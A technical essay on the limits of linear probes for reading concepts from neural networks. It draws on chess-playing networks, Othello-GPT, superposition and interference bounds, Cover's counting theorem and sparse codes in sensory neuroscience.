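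Surprisingly, probes of the 6×6 network could also detect a material advantage and an available checkmate before any training. Hammersborg and Strümke attribute this to the skip connections and the larger network. This is plausible for material, because whether one side has more pieces depends only on the sign of a weighted sum of the raw board, and skip connections help to carry the board forward. Checkmate is a more complicated pattern, but a probe can do better than chance by detecting things that tend to accompany it, such as an extra queen. A probe of the raw board would have tested both explanations, as would an untrained 6×6 network without skip connections, but the paper reports neither. In any case, only an increase over the score before training can be attributed to learning.

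In their later study, Hammersborg and Strümke studied Leela Chess Zero, an open project that follows AlphaZero's method and generates games on volunteers' computers. They probed 12 training checkpoints of a network with 20 residual blocks, as in AlphaZero, and found patterns very similar to those McGrath and colleagues had found. Check was the first concept to become strongly represented, followed by threats to either side's queen. They tried two L1 weights, 0.01 and 0.001, and reported the better score for each probe. They also repeated their random-label check alongside the eight real concepts, and the paper plots those scores without discussing them.

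The Leela result makes it unlikely that check is inherently hard to read with a sparse linear probe. The difficulty must come from the 4×5 network, its training or the strength of the penalty, but the published scores do not show which.

### Othello and the choice of labels

The clearest case of a misleading probe failure comes from Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board and flip the discs they trap. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict a legal next move given only the names of the squares already played. After training on 20 million random games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93% before training. It did almost as well when they left one of the four possible opening moves out of the training data, so it had not simply memorised sequences.

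To predict legal moves this well, a network would seem to need to keep track of the current board. Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than the 27–29% for an untrained network. Non-linear probes, with one hidden layer, were wrong on as few as 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represents the board, it does not do so in a simple linear form. They also altered the activations until the non-linear probe's output was a board with one disc changed, and the network's predictions changed to match the new board. So the network was using information that the linear probes had not detected.

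In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network with different labels, marking each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The table gives the probes' lowest and highest accuracy across the layers.

| Probe | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
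| Non-linear: black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

A small example shows why the labels matter so much. Let t be 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. Let c be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours".

| To move | Disc | t | c | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | black | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Black | white | 1 | −1 | −1 |
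| White | black | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| White | white | −1 | −1 | 1 |

In every row m = t × c, and therefore c = t × m. Suppose two units output t and m. A linear probe for "mine" only needs to read the second unit. A probe for "black" would have to be positive for (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and negative for (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No weighted sum has this pattern of signs, as with the two bishops. With the new labels, the experimenter does the multiplication before fitting the probe, which is easy because the number of moves played normally shows whose turn it is. A separate probe for "black" fitted only on Black's turns would also work, since t is then always 1 and c equals m.

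The example also helps explain why the black-and-white probes levelled off near 75%. About 53% of the squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty, and whether a square is empty does not depend on whose turn it is. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 76% of the time.

Nanda and colleagues then tested whether the network uses the directions their probes had found. They added the "mine" direction for a square to the activations and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the change to 0.10, slightly below the 0.12 for the non-linear method. Representing discs relative to the player to move suits the game, because the legal moves depend on which discs belong to that player. Labelling the board by colour is, in the paper's phrase, "projecting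 our preconceptions". AlphaZero's designers had avoided this problem by giving their network each position from the viewpoint of the side to move.

Lee and colleagues cite the contrast between 62–75% and 99% as evidence that the choice of feature determines whether a representation appears linear. The board representation seems robust. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that probe accuracy at a given layer was similar in smaller versions of Othello-GPT, and that interventions worked about as well in a network with four layers and one attention head as in the original. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on the game and reported up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board without supervision.

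### Human concepts in a chess transformer

Falling probe accuracy in deeper layers has also led to the stronger claim that networks become less human as they become better at a task. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) probed an 18-layer transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without search. The network takes a position as text, followed by a move. They tested six strategic concepts, such as knight outposts and control of the centre, using labels from the Strategic Test Suite, 1,500 positions that experts sorted by theme. Linear probes were mostly 70–85% accurate in layers 2 and 5, but accuracy fell to 50–65% by layer 15 (chance is 50%). Lomasov and colleagues interpret this as a drift towards "alien" representations.

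There are at least three other possible explanations. First, the network may have finished using the concepts by layer 15. The linear probes read only the activation at the last token, which the network uses to estimate how good the move is. Late in the calculation, that token may need to hold little besides the estimate. Second, the network may use related concepts with different boundaries, as AlphaZero seems to do with material. Third, it may have stored the same concepts in a non-linear form.

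Lomasov and colleagues did fit a small neural probe that reads all the tokens, and its accuracy fell with depth as well. But this probe was poor from the start, averaging 57–67% across the six concepts on standard chess, compared with 71–82% for logistic regression. In principle it could reproduce the logistic probe by giving zero weight to the tokens that probe doesn't read and keeping its hidden units in the range where a ReLU is linear. Its lower score therefore suggests a fitting problem, perhaps too few examples or too strong a penalty, so it cannot rule out a non-linear format.

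The early scores may be high because each position came with the move that the network had chosen, and several themes describe kinds of move. If the theme is "advancement of the a, b or c pawns" and the move advances the b-pawn, a probe could predict the label from the move alone. Later layers would be less likely to preserve the exact move as they turn it into an evaluation. Probes of the raw input would test this conjecture, but the paper reports no such control, nor one with an untrained network or random labels.

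The labels are also less exact than in the other chess studies, where a program can verify a label such as whether a king is in check. The test suite labels each position with the theme an expert chose it to illustrate, and a position labeled as a knight outpost may well contain an open file too.

Lomasov and colleagues also tested their probes on 240 positions from Chess960, in which the pieces start on shuffled squares. They report that accuracy dropped by 10–20% and conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. In their own table, the drop for probes trained on standard chess ranges from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points. These probes may also have learned features specific to standard positions, so some of the drop may come from the probes rather than the network.

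Testing the wider claim that networks' concepts diverge from human ones as the networks get stronger requires comparing weaker and stronger networks. Comparing layers within one network isn't enough, because a deeper layer is a later stage of the same calculation rather than a better player. Comparing AlphaZero at different points in its training comes closer. As its play improved, its activations first became more predictive of Stockfish's threats term, then less. But probes could still detect many other human concepts in the fully trained network.

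### When a low score is evidence of absence

A probe's failure to find a concept is informative only if the probe would probably have succeeded had the concept been there. Researchers can test this with a positive control, a concept they know is linearly present. One such control is the difference in piece counts on AlphaZero's raw board, which the sparse probe failed to detect. A low score from that probe is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent if the concept may need hundreds of units.

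The 4×5 agent could be tested in the same way. If an unpenalised probe trained on the same 500,000 positions detected check, the penalty would explain the earlier failure. If it failed too, separate probes could be trained for check by each type of piece, or for each square the king may occupy. These could reveal a format that the general label obscures, as separate probes for each player's turns would in Othello. A non-linear probe could detect a wider range of formats, with an untrained network as a control. If all of these probes failed at every layer, it would be reasonable to conclude that the network plays without representing check and that the search program compensates for the gap.

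Even a successful probe does not show whether the network uses the concept it detects. In the second half of Othello games, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, which suggested that the network had a shortcut and no longer needed the board. But when they changed the board representation in such positions, the predicted moves changed to match, which showed that the network was still using it.

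## How few active features keep interference low enough for a linear probe

A linear probe can misread a feature even when the layer stores it linearly and the researcher's labels match it exactly. The directions of different features overlap, so other active features also change the probe's output. This interference depends mainly on how many other features are active in the same input, so it is usually lower when features are sparse.

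Let a layer have d units and store m features, each with a direction aᵢ of length 1 and a strength zᵢ. If the activation vector h is again the sum of these directions, each scaled by its strength, a probe for feature i with weights w computes

w · h = zᵢ(w · aᵢ) + Σⱼ zⱼ(w · aⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the other features. The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. Each active feature contributes its strength times its overlap with the probe, w · aⱼ, while inactive features contribute nothing. Some overlap is unavoidable once m exceeds d.

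### Error rates with random directions

In a layer with d units, the overlap of two random unit vectors averages zero and has variance 1/d. The overlap is one vector's coordinate along the other, and the squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1, so each is 1/d on average. If the layer has 4,096 units and its feature directions are random, a typical overlap is therefore 1/64, or about 0.016.

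Suppose the probe uses the feature's own direction, w = aᵢ, every active feature has strength 1, and the feature counts as detected when the probe's reading exceeds 0.5. If the feature is absent and k others are active, the reading is a sum of k small overlaps. Their variances add up to k/d, so the interference is roughly normal with mean 0 and standard deviation √(k/d). If the feature is present, the reading centres on 1 instead, with almost the same spread. The threshold is halfway between the two means, so false alarms and misses are about equally likely.

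| Active features (k) | Standard deviation of interference | Distance to threshold, in standard deviations | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.06 | 8 | about 0 |
| 256 | 0.25 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 1,024 | 0.5 | 1 | 16% |

A probe with an error rate of 2.3% can still be wrong about most of the inputs it flags if the concept is rare. On a balanced test set like those in the chess studies, the probe would be 97.7% accurate and score 0.95. But suppose only one input in 1,000 contains the concept. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 contain it, and the probe flags about 98 of them. It also wrongly flags about 2,270 of the other 99,900, so only about 4% of the flagged inputs contain the concept.

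Weak features are harder to detect. At k = 256, a feature with strength 0.25 is no larger than a typical fluctuation in the interference. Rescaling the whole activation vector, as many networks do between layers, doesn't help, because it scales the signal and the interference equally.

### What a trained probe can improve

Training can move the probe's threshold. In the example with 256 active features, a threshold of 0.75 reduces false alarms to about 0.13% and raises precision, the share of flagged inputs that contain the concept, from 4% to 38%. But the probe then misses 16% of the inputs that contain the concept.

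Training can also turn the probe away from the feature's own direction. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, illustrate this with two features, "cat" and "happy", whose directions overlap. If, for example, "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has the direction (0.6, 0.8), a probe along (1, 0) picks up 0.6 of any happiness in the input. A probe with weights (1, −0.75) still detects "cat" at full strength, but its overlap with "happy" is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. The probe has to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' directions, but it doesn't have to line up with its own feature's direction.

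A probe that predicts a concept well does not necessarily point along the direction in which the network stores it. Garg and colleagues construct an example from nearly perpendicular vectors cᵢ. They add a multiple of one shared vector to get the feature directions and a multiple of a different shared vector to get the probes. If the multiple is 3, any two feature directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, and each probe has a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with its own feature's direction. Given enough dimensions, the probes still read every feature accurately. This geometry is impossible if the feature directions and the probes must all have lengths close to 1.

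Choosing better probe directions can reduce interference only by a limited amount. The overlaps of every probe with every feature form an m × m table, scaled so that each probe's overlap with its own feature is 1. Each entry is the dot product of two d-dimensional vectors, so the table has rank at most d, meaning at most d of its rows are linearly independent. With this rank and ones on the diagonal, the table's squared entries must sum to at least m²/d. Subtracting the diagonal ones leaves each probe with a total squared overlap of at least m/d − 1 on average, compared with about m/d for random directions. If all features are equally common and occur independently, the best probes therefore reduce the variance of the interference by only a fraction d/m. With ten times as many features as units, that is a tenth, which lowers the error rate at k = 256 from 2.3% to about 1.8%.

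Features in real networks are unlikely to be equally common or strong. A trained probe can do much better when a few frequent or strong features cause most of the interference, because it can overlap less with those features and more with rare ones.

### Linear storage without linear access

Garg and colleagues distinguish linear representation, which means that features are stored as directions, from linear accessibility, which means that a weighted sum of the activations recovers each feature's strength to within some error ε. The argument that later layers can easily use linear features treats these two properties as one. Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions each property requires if at most k of m features are active at once.

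The answer for linear representation comes from compressed sensing, which studies how to recover a long, mostly zero list of numbers from a few measurements. In *Near Optimal Signal Recovery From Random Projections*, Candès and Tao showed that slightly more than k random measurements can be nearly as informative as knowing the k largest entries. If exactly k of m features are active, about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough, up to a constant factor, to recover every strength exactly. The standard method chooses, from all the lists of strengths that would produce the observed activation vector, the one with the smallest sum of absolute values.

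This method is not linear, and a small example shows why that matters. Place three feature directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and let one feature be active at a time. An algorithm that knows this can see which of the three directions the activation vector lies along and read off the strength. A linear probe for the first feature would have to be perpendicular to both of the others to ignore them, and in a plane only the zero vector is. The algorithm considers the whole vector and rejects explanations that need more features, while a linear probe adds up every contribution without knowing where it came from. (In this example, a probe with a threshold could still detect that the first feature is present, but it could not recover all three strengths.)

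Garg and colleagues prove that if linear probes must work for every combination of k active features, the number of dimensions must grow roughly as k². About k² log m dimensions are enough, and at least about (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary. Doubling k therefore roughly quadruples the number of dimensions that linear probes need, while the number that compressed sensing needs only roughly doubles.

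The proof that k² log m dimensions suffice uses random directions, with each probe pointing along its own feature. In d dimensions, two random directions overlap by more than μ with a probability of at most 2e^(−dμ²/2). This probability falls so quickly with d that about (log m)/μ² dimensions keep the overlaps between all m features below μ. If μ = ε/k, the total error stays below k × ε/k = ε even when all k active features push a reading the same way. The number of dimensions needed is then about (k² log m)/ε².

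The lower bound must hold for every choice of directions and probes, including choices where the two differ. Garg and colleagues again use the m × m table of overlaps. Alon (2003) proved that a table with ones on the diagonal and only small numbers elsewhere must have a high rank, but the overlap table has rank at most d. If d is too small, any group of about m/(4k) features must therefore contain a pair in which one feature overlaps with the other's probe by more than ε/k.

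These pairs form a graph, with a point for each feature and a line joining the two features in each pair. Every large group of points includes two joined by a line, so by Turán's theorem, a classical result about graphs, there must be enough lines that at least one probe has 2k large overlaps. At least k of these overlaps have the same sign, so an input with exactly k of those features active shifts the probe's reading by more than k × ε/k = ε, and the probe fails.

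A unit in the next layer also has a bias and an activation function such as ReLU, but using these to filter out interference doesn't change the result much. For features that are simply present or absent, Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for probes whose output only has to fall on the correct side of a threshold, provided k is less than √m. An activation function that never decreases preserves the order of the values it receives, so if a threshold on the unit's output separates inputs that contain a feature from those that don't, a threshold on its weighted sum does too.

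A layer can therefore store its features linearly but too densely for linear probes to read them all reliably. But if k stays fixed, the number of features that linear probes can read grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

### Worst cases and typical inputs

The requirement that probes work for every combination of features is very strict. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, asks what happens if the set of active features is fixed first and the directions are then random. Without additional noise, the probability that the interference in one reading exceeds ε is at most 2e^(−dε²/(2k)). Adding this up over all m features shows that every reading is accurate to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, if

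d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ).

The number of dimensions now grows with k rather than k².

The difference is large in the example with 4,096 units. Suppose the layer stores a million features, the allowed error is 0.5 and the allowed probability of failure is 1%. Vompa's formula guarantees accurate readings of all million features when up to 26 are active at once. The argument that Garg and colleagues use for their upper bound keeps all overlaps below about 0.126, which guarantees accurate readings for every combination of up to three active features.

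Both results hold because they concern different inputs. Among a million random directions, the eight that overlap most with a given probe each overlap with it by about 0.07, so they push the reading past 0.5 if they are all active together. Eight features chosen without regard to the probe would partly cancel, and their combined interference would typically be about 0.04. Nearly every probe has a bad combination, so a guarantee for all combinations has to allow for it, even though it almost never occurs by chance.

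Vompa's setting is more relevant to a probe's average accuracy on ordinary inputs. The worst case matters more if someone can search for inputs that fool the probe. The guarantee for 26 active features is also compatible with the 2.3% error rate at 256, because the guarantee covers a million readings at once. With 256 active features, a single probe would be wrong only occasionally, but a million probes would produce about 23,000 false alarms per input.

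Vompa checked the predictions in simulations with up to 24 active features, 4,096 stored features and 512 dimensions, running 40,000 trials for each combination of settings. A version of the formula based on the normal distribution came close to the observed failure rate when failures were rare. The simulations also used random directions, so they test the mathematics but not whether it applies to trained networks, and Vompa calls the connection to language models speculative.

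Vompa also cites work showing that transformers can carry out the kind of non-linear, iterative recovery used in compressed sensing. If they do so in practice, a network could use several layers to extract features packed too densely for a linear probe. This would be another way for a network to use a concept that a probe on one layer cannot read reliably, even though that layer stores the concept as a direction.

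### Rare features and tighter packing

So far, the number of stored features has been fixed, but a network can store more features as they become rarer. *Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrates this by training small networks. Each network compresses a list of feature strengths x, most of them zero, into a shorter vector h = Wx, then reconstructs the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Each feature is active with probability p, and an active feature's strength is a random number between 0 and 1. Training penalises squared errors, with more weight on features designated as important.

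The simplest case has one hidden unit and two equally important features, each active with probability p. The network can store the first feature alone and output a constant guess for the second, which gives an average squared error of p/3 − p²/4. Or it can store both in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂, and output ReLU(h) for the first and ReLU(−h) for the second. This is exact if only one feature is active. If both are, they partly cancel, and each output is too low by the smaller of the two strengths. The average squared error over all inputs is then p²/3, so storing both is better whenever p is below 4/7. At p = 0.05, it reduces the error by a factor of about 19. The advantage grows as features become rarer, because halving p halves the probability that a given feature is active but quarters the probability that both are.

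Storing more features than dimensions is worthwhile only with the ReLU at the output. Without it, each feature would produce a negative reading for the other even when active alone. The ReLU sets negative readings to zero, so negative interference from a single active feature causes no error, and a small negative bias can remove weak positive interference.

In one experiment, a network had five features of different importance and a two-dimensional hidden layer. If each feature is active with probability p, the average number active at once is p times the number of stored features.

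| Probability that a feature is active | Features stored | Average number of stored features active |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2, perpendicular | 2 |
| 20% | 4, in two opposed pairs | 0.8 |
| 10% | 5, in a pentagon | 0.5 |

Making the features ten times rarer reduced the number of stored features active at once by a factor of only four, because the network stored more of them. It stored all five and might have stored more if there had been more. In a larger experiment with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the number of stored features also rose as the features became rarer, but it stayed close to two per dimension over a wide range of rarity.

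In the layer with 4,096 units, this effect could cancel all the benefit of rarer features. Suppose each feature is active in one input in 1,000. If the layer stores 16,000 features, 16 are active on average and a linear probe makes almost no errors. If it stores 256,000, 256 are active on average and the error rate is 2.3%. The toy models do not show how many features a large network would store. Training adds features as long as they improve the network's predictions, and the resulting interference may be low enough for good predictions but too high to detect a rare concept with few false alarms.

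Trained directions also differ from random ones. In the toy models, features that tended to occur together took perpendicular directions where there was room, which reduces interference on ordinary inputs. Features that never occurred together took opposite directions, so they interfere only when an unusual input contains both. Vompa's example of an unusual combination is "Christmas in July". "Christmas" and "December" can have similar directions, so December normally helps a probe detect Christmas, but that help is missing in July. A test set of ordinary text would not reveal this problem.

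When hidden dimensions were scarce, the toy networks sometimes merged two features that always occurred together into one direction and lost the difference between them. No probe of the hidden layer can recover that difference.

### Whether the number of active features is well defined

The bounds depend on k, but k has a definite value only if there is one correct way to split activation vectors into features. With more directions than dimensions, any vector can be written as a weighted sum of the directions in infinitely many ways, but requiring the sum to be sparse can leave only one.

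Sparse data can determine the feature directions even when they are unknown. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, assume that no two different combinations of at most k features produce the same vector, a common condition in compressed sensing. They prove that, given enough suitable samples, only one set of m directions can reproduce the data with at most k features per sample, apart from changes in the order and scale of the directions. For example, if only one feature is active at a time, each sample lies along one direction, so m samples can reveal all m directions.

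The number of samples the proofs require grows very quickly with the number of features active at a time. For 100 features with three active, 646,800 random samples are enough if they cover every combination equally. With ten active, the proofs require about 190 trillion. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem is better evidence that a unique answer can exist than that anyone can find it.

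*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) extends the result to alternative descriptions of a different size. If every combination of K features occurs with enough variety in their strengths, no other exact description can use fewer than K active features per input. A description with fewer directions in total must use at least 2K active features on some inputs. Both bounds apply only to sets of directions in which small combinations remain clearly distinguishable.

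These theorems assume that an exact sparse description exists, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the strength of the conclusion could be a reason to doubt this assumption. Their tests on two text-embedding models give partial support, since about 70% of the directions in a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 features reappeared in every larger one. But real features do not occur in every combination, and when two features always appear together, we cannot tell from the data whether they are one feature or two.

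### Sparse features and active units

None of these calculations involves the number of active units. Feature sparsity doesn't imply activation sparsity. With random directions, as in the earlier example with four units, a single active feature makes nearly every unit active, and a linear probe still reads it perfectly.

Sparse activations do not reduce interference by themselves either. Suppose each feature uses only 64 of the 4,096 units, chosen at random, with a value of +1/8 or −1/8 on each. When 16 features are active, only about 22% of the units are active. Two features share one unit on average, and each shared unit adds +1/64 or −1/64 to their overlap. The average squared overlap is therefore 1/4,096, the same as for dense random directions, so the interference still has a standard deviation of 0.06 for 16 active features and 0.25 for 256. More than a third of the pairs have no overlap,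 but the overlaps among the other pairs are large enough to keep the average squared overlap the same.

Interference disappears if each feature has its own unit. The number of active units then equals the number of active features, but the layer can hold at most 4,096 features.

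## How a sparse, wide code can make classes linearly separable

Sparse activations might help a linear probe, even though they do not reduce interference by themselves. A linear probe can detect a concept without error only if a flat boundary separates every input that has the concept from every input that does not. Two classes that can be separated this way are called linearly separable. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) argued in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* that sparsity makes linear separability more likely.

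Glorot and colleagues argue that sparse representations are more likely to be linearly separable "simply because the information is represented in a high-dimensional space". They add that a sparse code can also match data that are already sparse, such as text. But a layer has as many dimensions as it has units, whether its activations are sparse or dense. The argument therefore supports wide layers, and it supports sparse ones only if the sparsity comes with extra units. Glorot and colleagues also warn that, for a fixed number of units, too much sparsity can hurt a network's predictions by reducing its capacity.

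Glorot and colleagues trained 200 ReLU networks on handwritten digits with different penalties on the activations. They did not test separability directly, but each network ends in a linear classifier, so its error partly reflects how well the last hidden layer separates the classes in the training task. The error was about the same for networks with anywhere from 70% to almost 85% of their activations at zero, so extra sparsity in that range did no harm but brought no visible benefit.

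In another experiment, the networks predicted a restaurant's star rating based on which of 5,000 common words a review contained. The hidden layers also had 5,000 units each, so width did not vary.

| Network | Zeros | Typical error, in stars |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on the raw words | 99.4% | 0.885 |
| One ReLU layer | 28.9% | 0.807 |
| Three ReLU layers | 53.9% | 0.746 |
| Three tanh layers | 0% | 0.774 |

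The raw word lists were by far the sparsest representation, and the linear classifier did worst on them. The networks with hidden layers had the advantage of first learning from unlabelled reviews, but the three-layer ReLU network reached 0.833 even without that step. It also beat the network with tanh, a smooth activation function that produces no exact zeros, though the two functions differ in more than sparsity.

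### Counting the separable labellings

The benefit of extra dimensions has an exact measure. Take p inputs and consider every way of labelling each one 0 or 1, which gives 2^p labellings. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, used a counting theorem with roots in nineteenth-century geometry to find how many of them a linear classifier can separate. If the classifier has N adjustable numbers, counting the constant b as well as the weights, the answer is

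C(p, N) = 2 × [(p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1)],

where (n choose i) is the number of ways to pick i items from n. The formula requires the points to be in general position, which rules out coincidences such as three points on one line in a plane or four points on one plane in space.

For the four corners of a square, p = 4 and N = 3, so the count is 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. The two that a straight line cannot separate are exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and its opposite. The two bishops on squares of different colours were an example of exclusive-or. With four points in general position in three dimensions, N = 4 and the count is 2 × (1 + 3 + 3 + 1) = 16, so a flat boundary can separate every labelling.

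The proof in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) adds one point at a time. The corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) have eight labellings, all of which a line can separate. The next point is (1, 1). If a separating line can pass through this new corner, a slight shift puts the corner on either side, so the old labelling yields two separable ones. This works for six of the eight labellings. In the other two, (1, 0) and (0, 1) share a label and (0, 0) has the opposite one. Each of these allows only one label for the new corner, because the other would produce exclusive-or or its opposite. The four corners therefore have 6 × 2 + 2 = 14 separable labellings.

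When a linear probe has a large number N of adjustable weights, the share of labellings of p points that it can separate falls abruptly as p passes 2N. A probe with 1,000 weights can separate 98.9% of the labellings of 1,900 points, exactly half for 2,000 points, and 1.5% for 2,100. Cover therefore puts the capacity of a linear classifier at two random examples per weight.

Below that capacity, a perfect fit to the training examples is no evidence of a concept. Suppose an analyst fits a stripes classifier to 30 striped and 30 random pictures. If the layer has at least 59 units and the activation vectors are in general position, a flat boundary can separate the two sets no matter how the 60 pictures are divided. The AlphaZero probes, however, had at least three training positions per weight, so they were very unlikely to fit random labels perfectly, even without the L1 penalty.

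### Exclusive-or in two codes

Extra units help only if they compute something non-linear. A third unit that outputs x₁ + x₂ leaves the four corners of the square on a single plane, and a probe could already compute that sum from the first two units. But a non-linear layer can make exclusive-or separable without any extra units. The table shows two ways to do this, including the sparse code that the bishops network used.

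| Input (x₁, x₂) | Exclusive-or | Sparse code: ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁) | Denser code: ReLU(x₁ + x₂), ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (2, 1) |

In the sparse code, a probe computes exclusive-or by adding the two units. In the denser code, it subtracts twice the second unit from the first, which gives 0, 1, 1 and 0. Across the four inputs, units are active a quarter of the time in the sparse code and half the time in the denser code. Both probes classify every input correctly, so sparsity is not necessary for the separation, which the ReLU makes possible.

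Each code also merges two of the four inputs. The sparse code gives (0, 0) and (1, 1) the same activation vector, and the denser code does the same for (0, 1) and (1, 0). This leaves three distinct points in each code, so a line can separate only the 8 labellings that give the merged inputs the same label, compared with 14 of the 16 for the raw inputs. No probe can recover x₁ from either code. A layer can make all 16 labellings separable by keeping x₁ and x₂ and adding ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) as a third unit, which moves the corner (1, 1) off the plane of the other three.

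More generally, sparsity itself cannot be what makes classes separable. If we apply the same random rotation to all the activation vectors of a sparse layer, nearly every unit becomes active for nearly every input, but a probe with equally rotated weights gives exactly the same outputs as before. The rotation would affect a probe with an L1 penalty. For other linear probes, a sparse code can be better than a dense one only because it changes how similar the activation vectors of different inputs are.

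### One unit for each input

Sparsity reaches its limit when every input has a private unit that is active for that input alone. For the square, four units are enough:

ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁), ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂).

Of four units, the first outputs 1 only for the input (1, 0), the second only for (0, 1), the third only for (1, 1) and the fourth only for (0, 0). The first two form the sparse code for exclusive-or. When every input has a private unit, one that is active only for that input, a probe can separate any labelling by giving each unit a positive weight if its input has the label 1 and a negative weight otherwise.

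Such a probe does not generalize to new inputs. Suppose a layer had a private unit for every chess position, and a researcher trained a probe for check on 100,000 of them. The probe could classify all 100,000 correctly. But a new position activates a unit that was inactive throughout training, so the training data contain no information about its weight. If that weight is still zero, the probe outputs its constant b for every new position, and its score on a balanced test set is 0.

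Private units also prevent a probe from generalizing between inputs that share a property, as it could with a less extreme code. Suppose x₁ is colour and x₂ is shape, and we train a colour probe on a red square and a blue square. If one unit represents colour, the probe also works on circles. If each of the four combinations has a private unit, training on the squares gives the probe no information about the circles.

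### Easier detection, weaker evidence

Adding non-linear units to a layer lets linear probes separate more labellings of its inputs, so a probe is more likely to detect any given concept. But many of the additional labellings are arbitrary, and a probe's success is weak evidence about the network if nearly any labelling would pass the same test. For the four corners of a square, success rules out only exclusive-or and its opposite, and if an added unit moves the corners into three dimensions so that they no longer lie in a plane, it rules out nothing because a probe can separate every labelling.

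Testing on new inputs is a partial remedy, since a probe that has only memorised its examples will fail. Cover analysed when the training examples determine the class of a new input. He calls an input ambiguous if it could fall in either class, depending on which boundary is used to separate the training examples. Under his formula, with random labels and many dimensions, nearly every new input is ambiguous until there are two training examples per weight. About half are ambiguous at three examples per weight, and about a tenth at eleven.

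Inputs of the same class tend to lie close together, and training tends to place the boundary in the middle of the gap between classes. Both tendencies help in practice, but Cover left them out. In *curse of dimensionality*, a post on the pattern-recognition site 37steps, a lecturer says he taught a version of Cover's argument for 25 years as a reason to avoid spaces with many dimensions relative to the number of examples. He stopped because neural networks and other classifiers kept giving good results under those conditions. He still accepts the mathematics but thinks it has little bearing on data with real structure.

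Even on new inputs, a probe's high score may reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the network has learned. *Expressivity of expand-and-sparsify representations* (Dasgupta and Tosh, 2020) studies a layer that multiplies its input by random weights to produce a much longer list of numbers, then sets the k largest to 1 and the rest to 0. The paper proves that linear functions of this code can approximate any continuous function of the input if the code is long enough. On a finite set of chess positions, every yes-or-no concept agrees with some continuous function of the board. A wide enough random layer could therefore make check linearly decodable without any training, though the probe might need a vast number of labelled positions to learn it.

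If check is easier to decode from a wide, sparse network than from a narrow, dense one, the difference may therefore come from the code alone. A researcher can test this by fitting the same probe to an untrained layer with the same width and share of active units, or to arbitrary control labels.

### Generalisation and discrimination

Neuroscientists have studied the same trade-off because many sensory systems pass signals from a small, densely active group of neurons to a larger, sparsely active one. In the fly's sense of smell, 59% of neurons in the first group fire and 6% in the second, according to Mao and Ryali's *Sparseness and Expansion in Sensory Systems*.

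*The Sparseness of Mixed Selectivity Neurons Controls the Generalization–Discrimination Trade-Off* (Barak, Rigotti and Fusi, 2013) models neurons that mix several sources of information, such as shape and colour, through random connections. The neurons have to discriminate, by responding differently to similar inputs, but also generalise, by responding consistently to noisy versions of the same input. The share of inputs that activates a neuron controls the balance between the two, and the best share depends on the task.

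A simplified calculation shows why. Each unit has random, normally distributed weights and is active when its weighted sum exceeds a threshold. All inputs have equal length, and raising the threshold makes the code sparser. The table compares an input with a noisy copy of itself (cosine similarity 0.9) and with an input of the same shape but a different colour (cosine similarity 0.5). For the four combinations of two shapes and two colours, the last column gives the share of the variation in the units' outputs that follows the exclusive-or of shape and colour rather than either one alone.

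| Share of units active | Active units that stay active for a noisy copy | Active units that stay active for a different colour | Variation that follows exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 67% | 14% |
| 10% | 69% | 32% | 20% |
| 1% | 54% | 13% | 28% |

As the code becomes sparser, inputs that differ only in colour share fewer active units, and exclusive-or accounts for more of the variation. This makes a particular combination of shape and colour easier for a probe to detect. If each combination had its own private units, the last column would reach a third, the same as for shape or colour. But a sparser code is also less consistent when inputs are noisy. At 1% activity, nearly half of an input's active units turn off when the input changes slightly. A task with fine distinctions and clean inputs therefore favours a sparser code than one with broad categories and noisy inputs.

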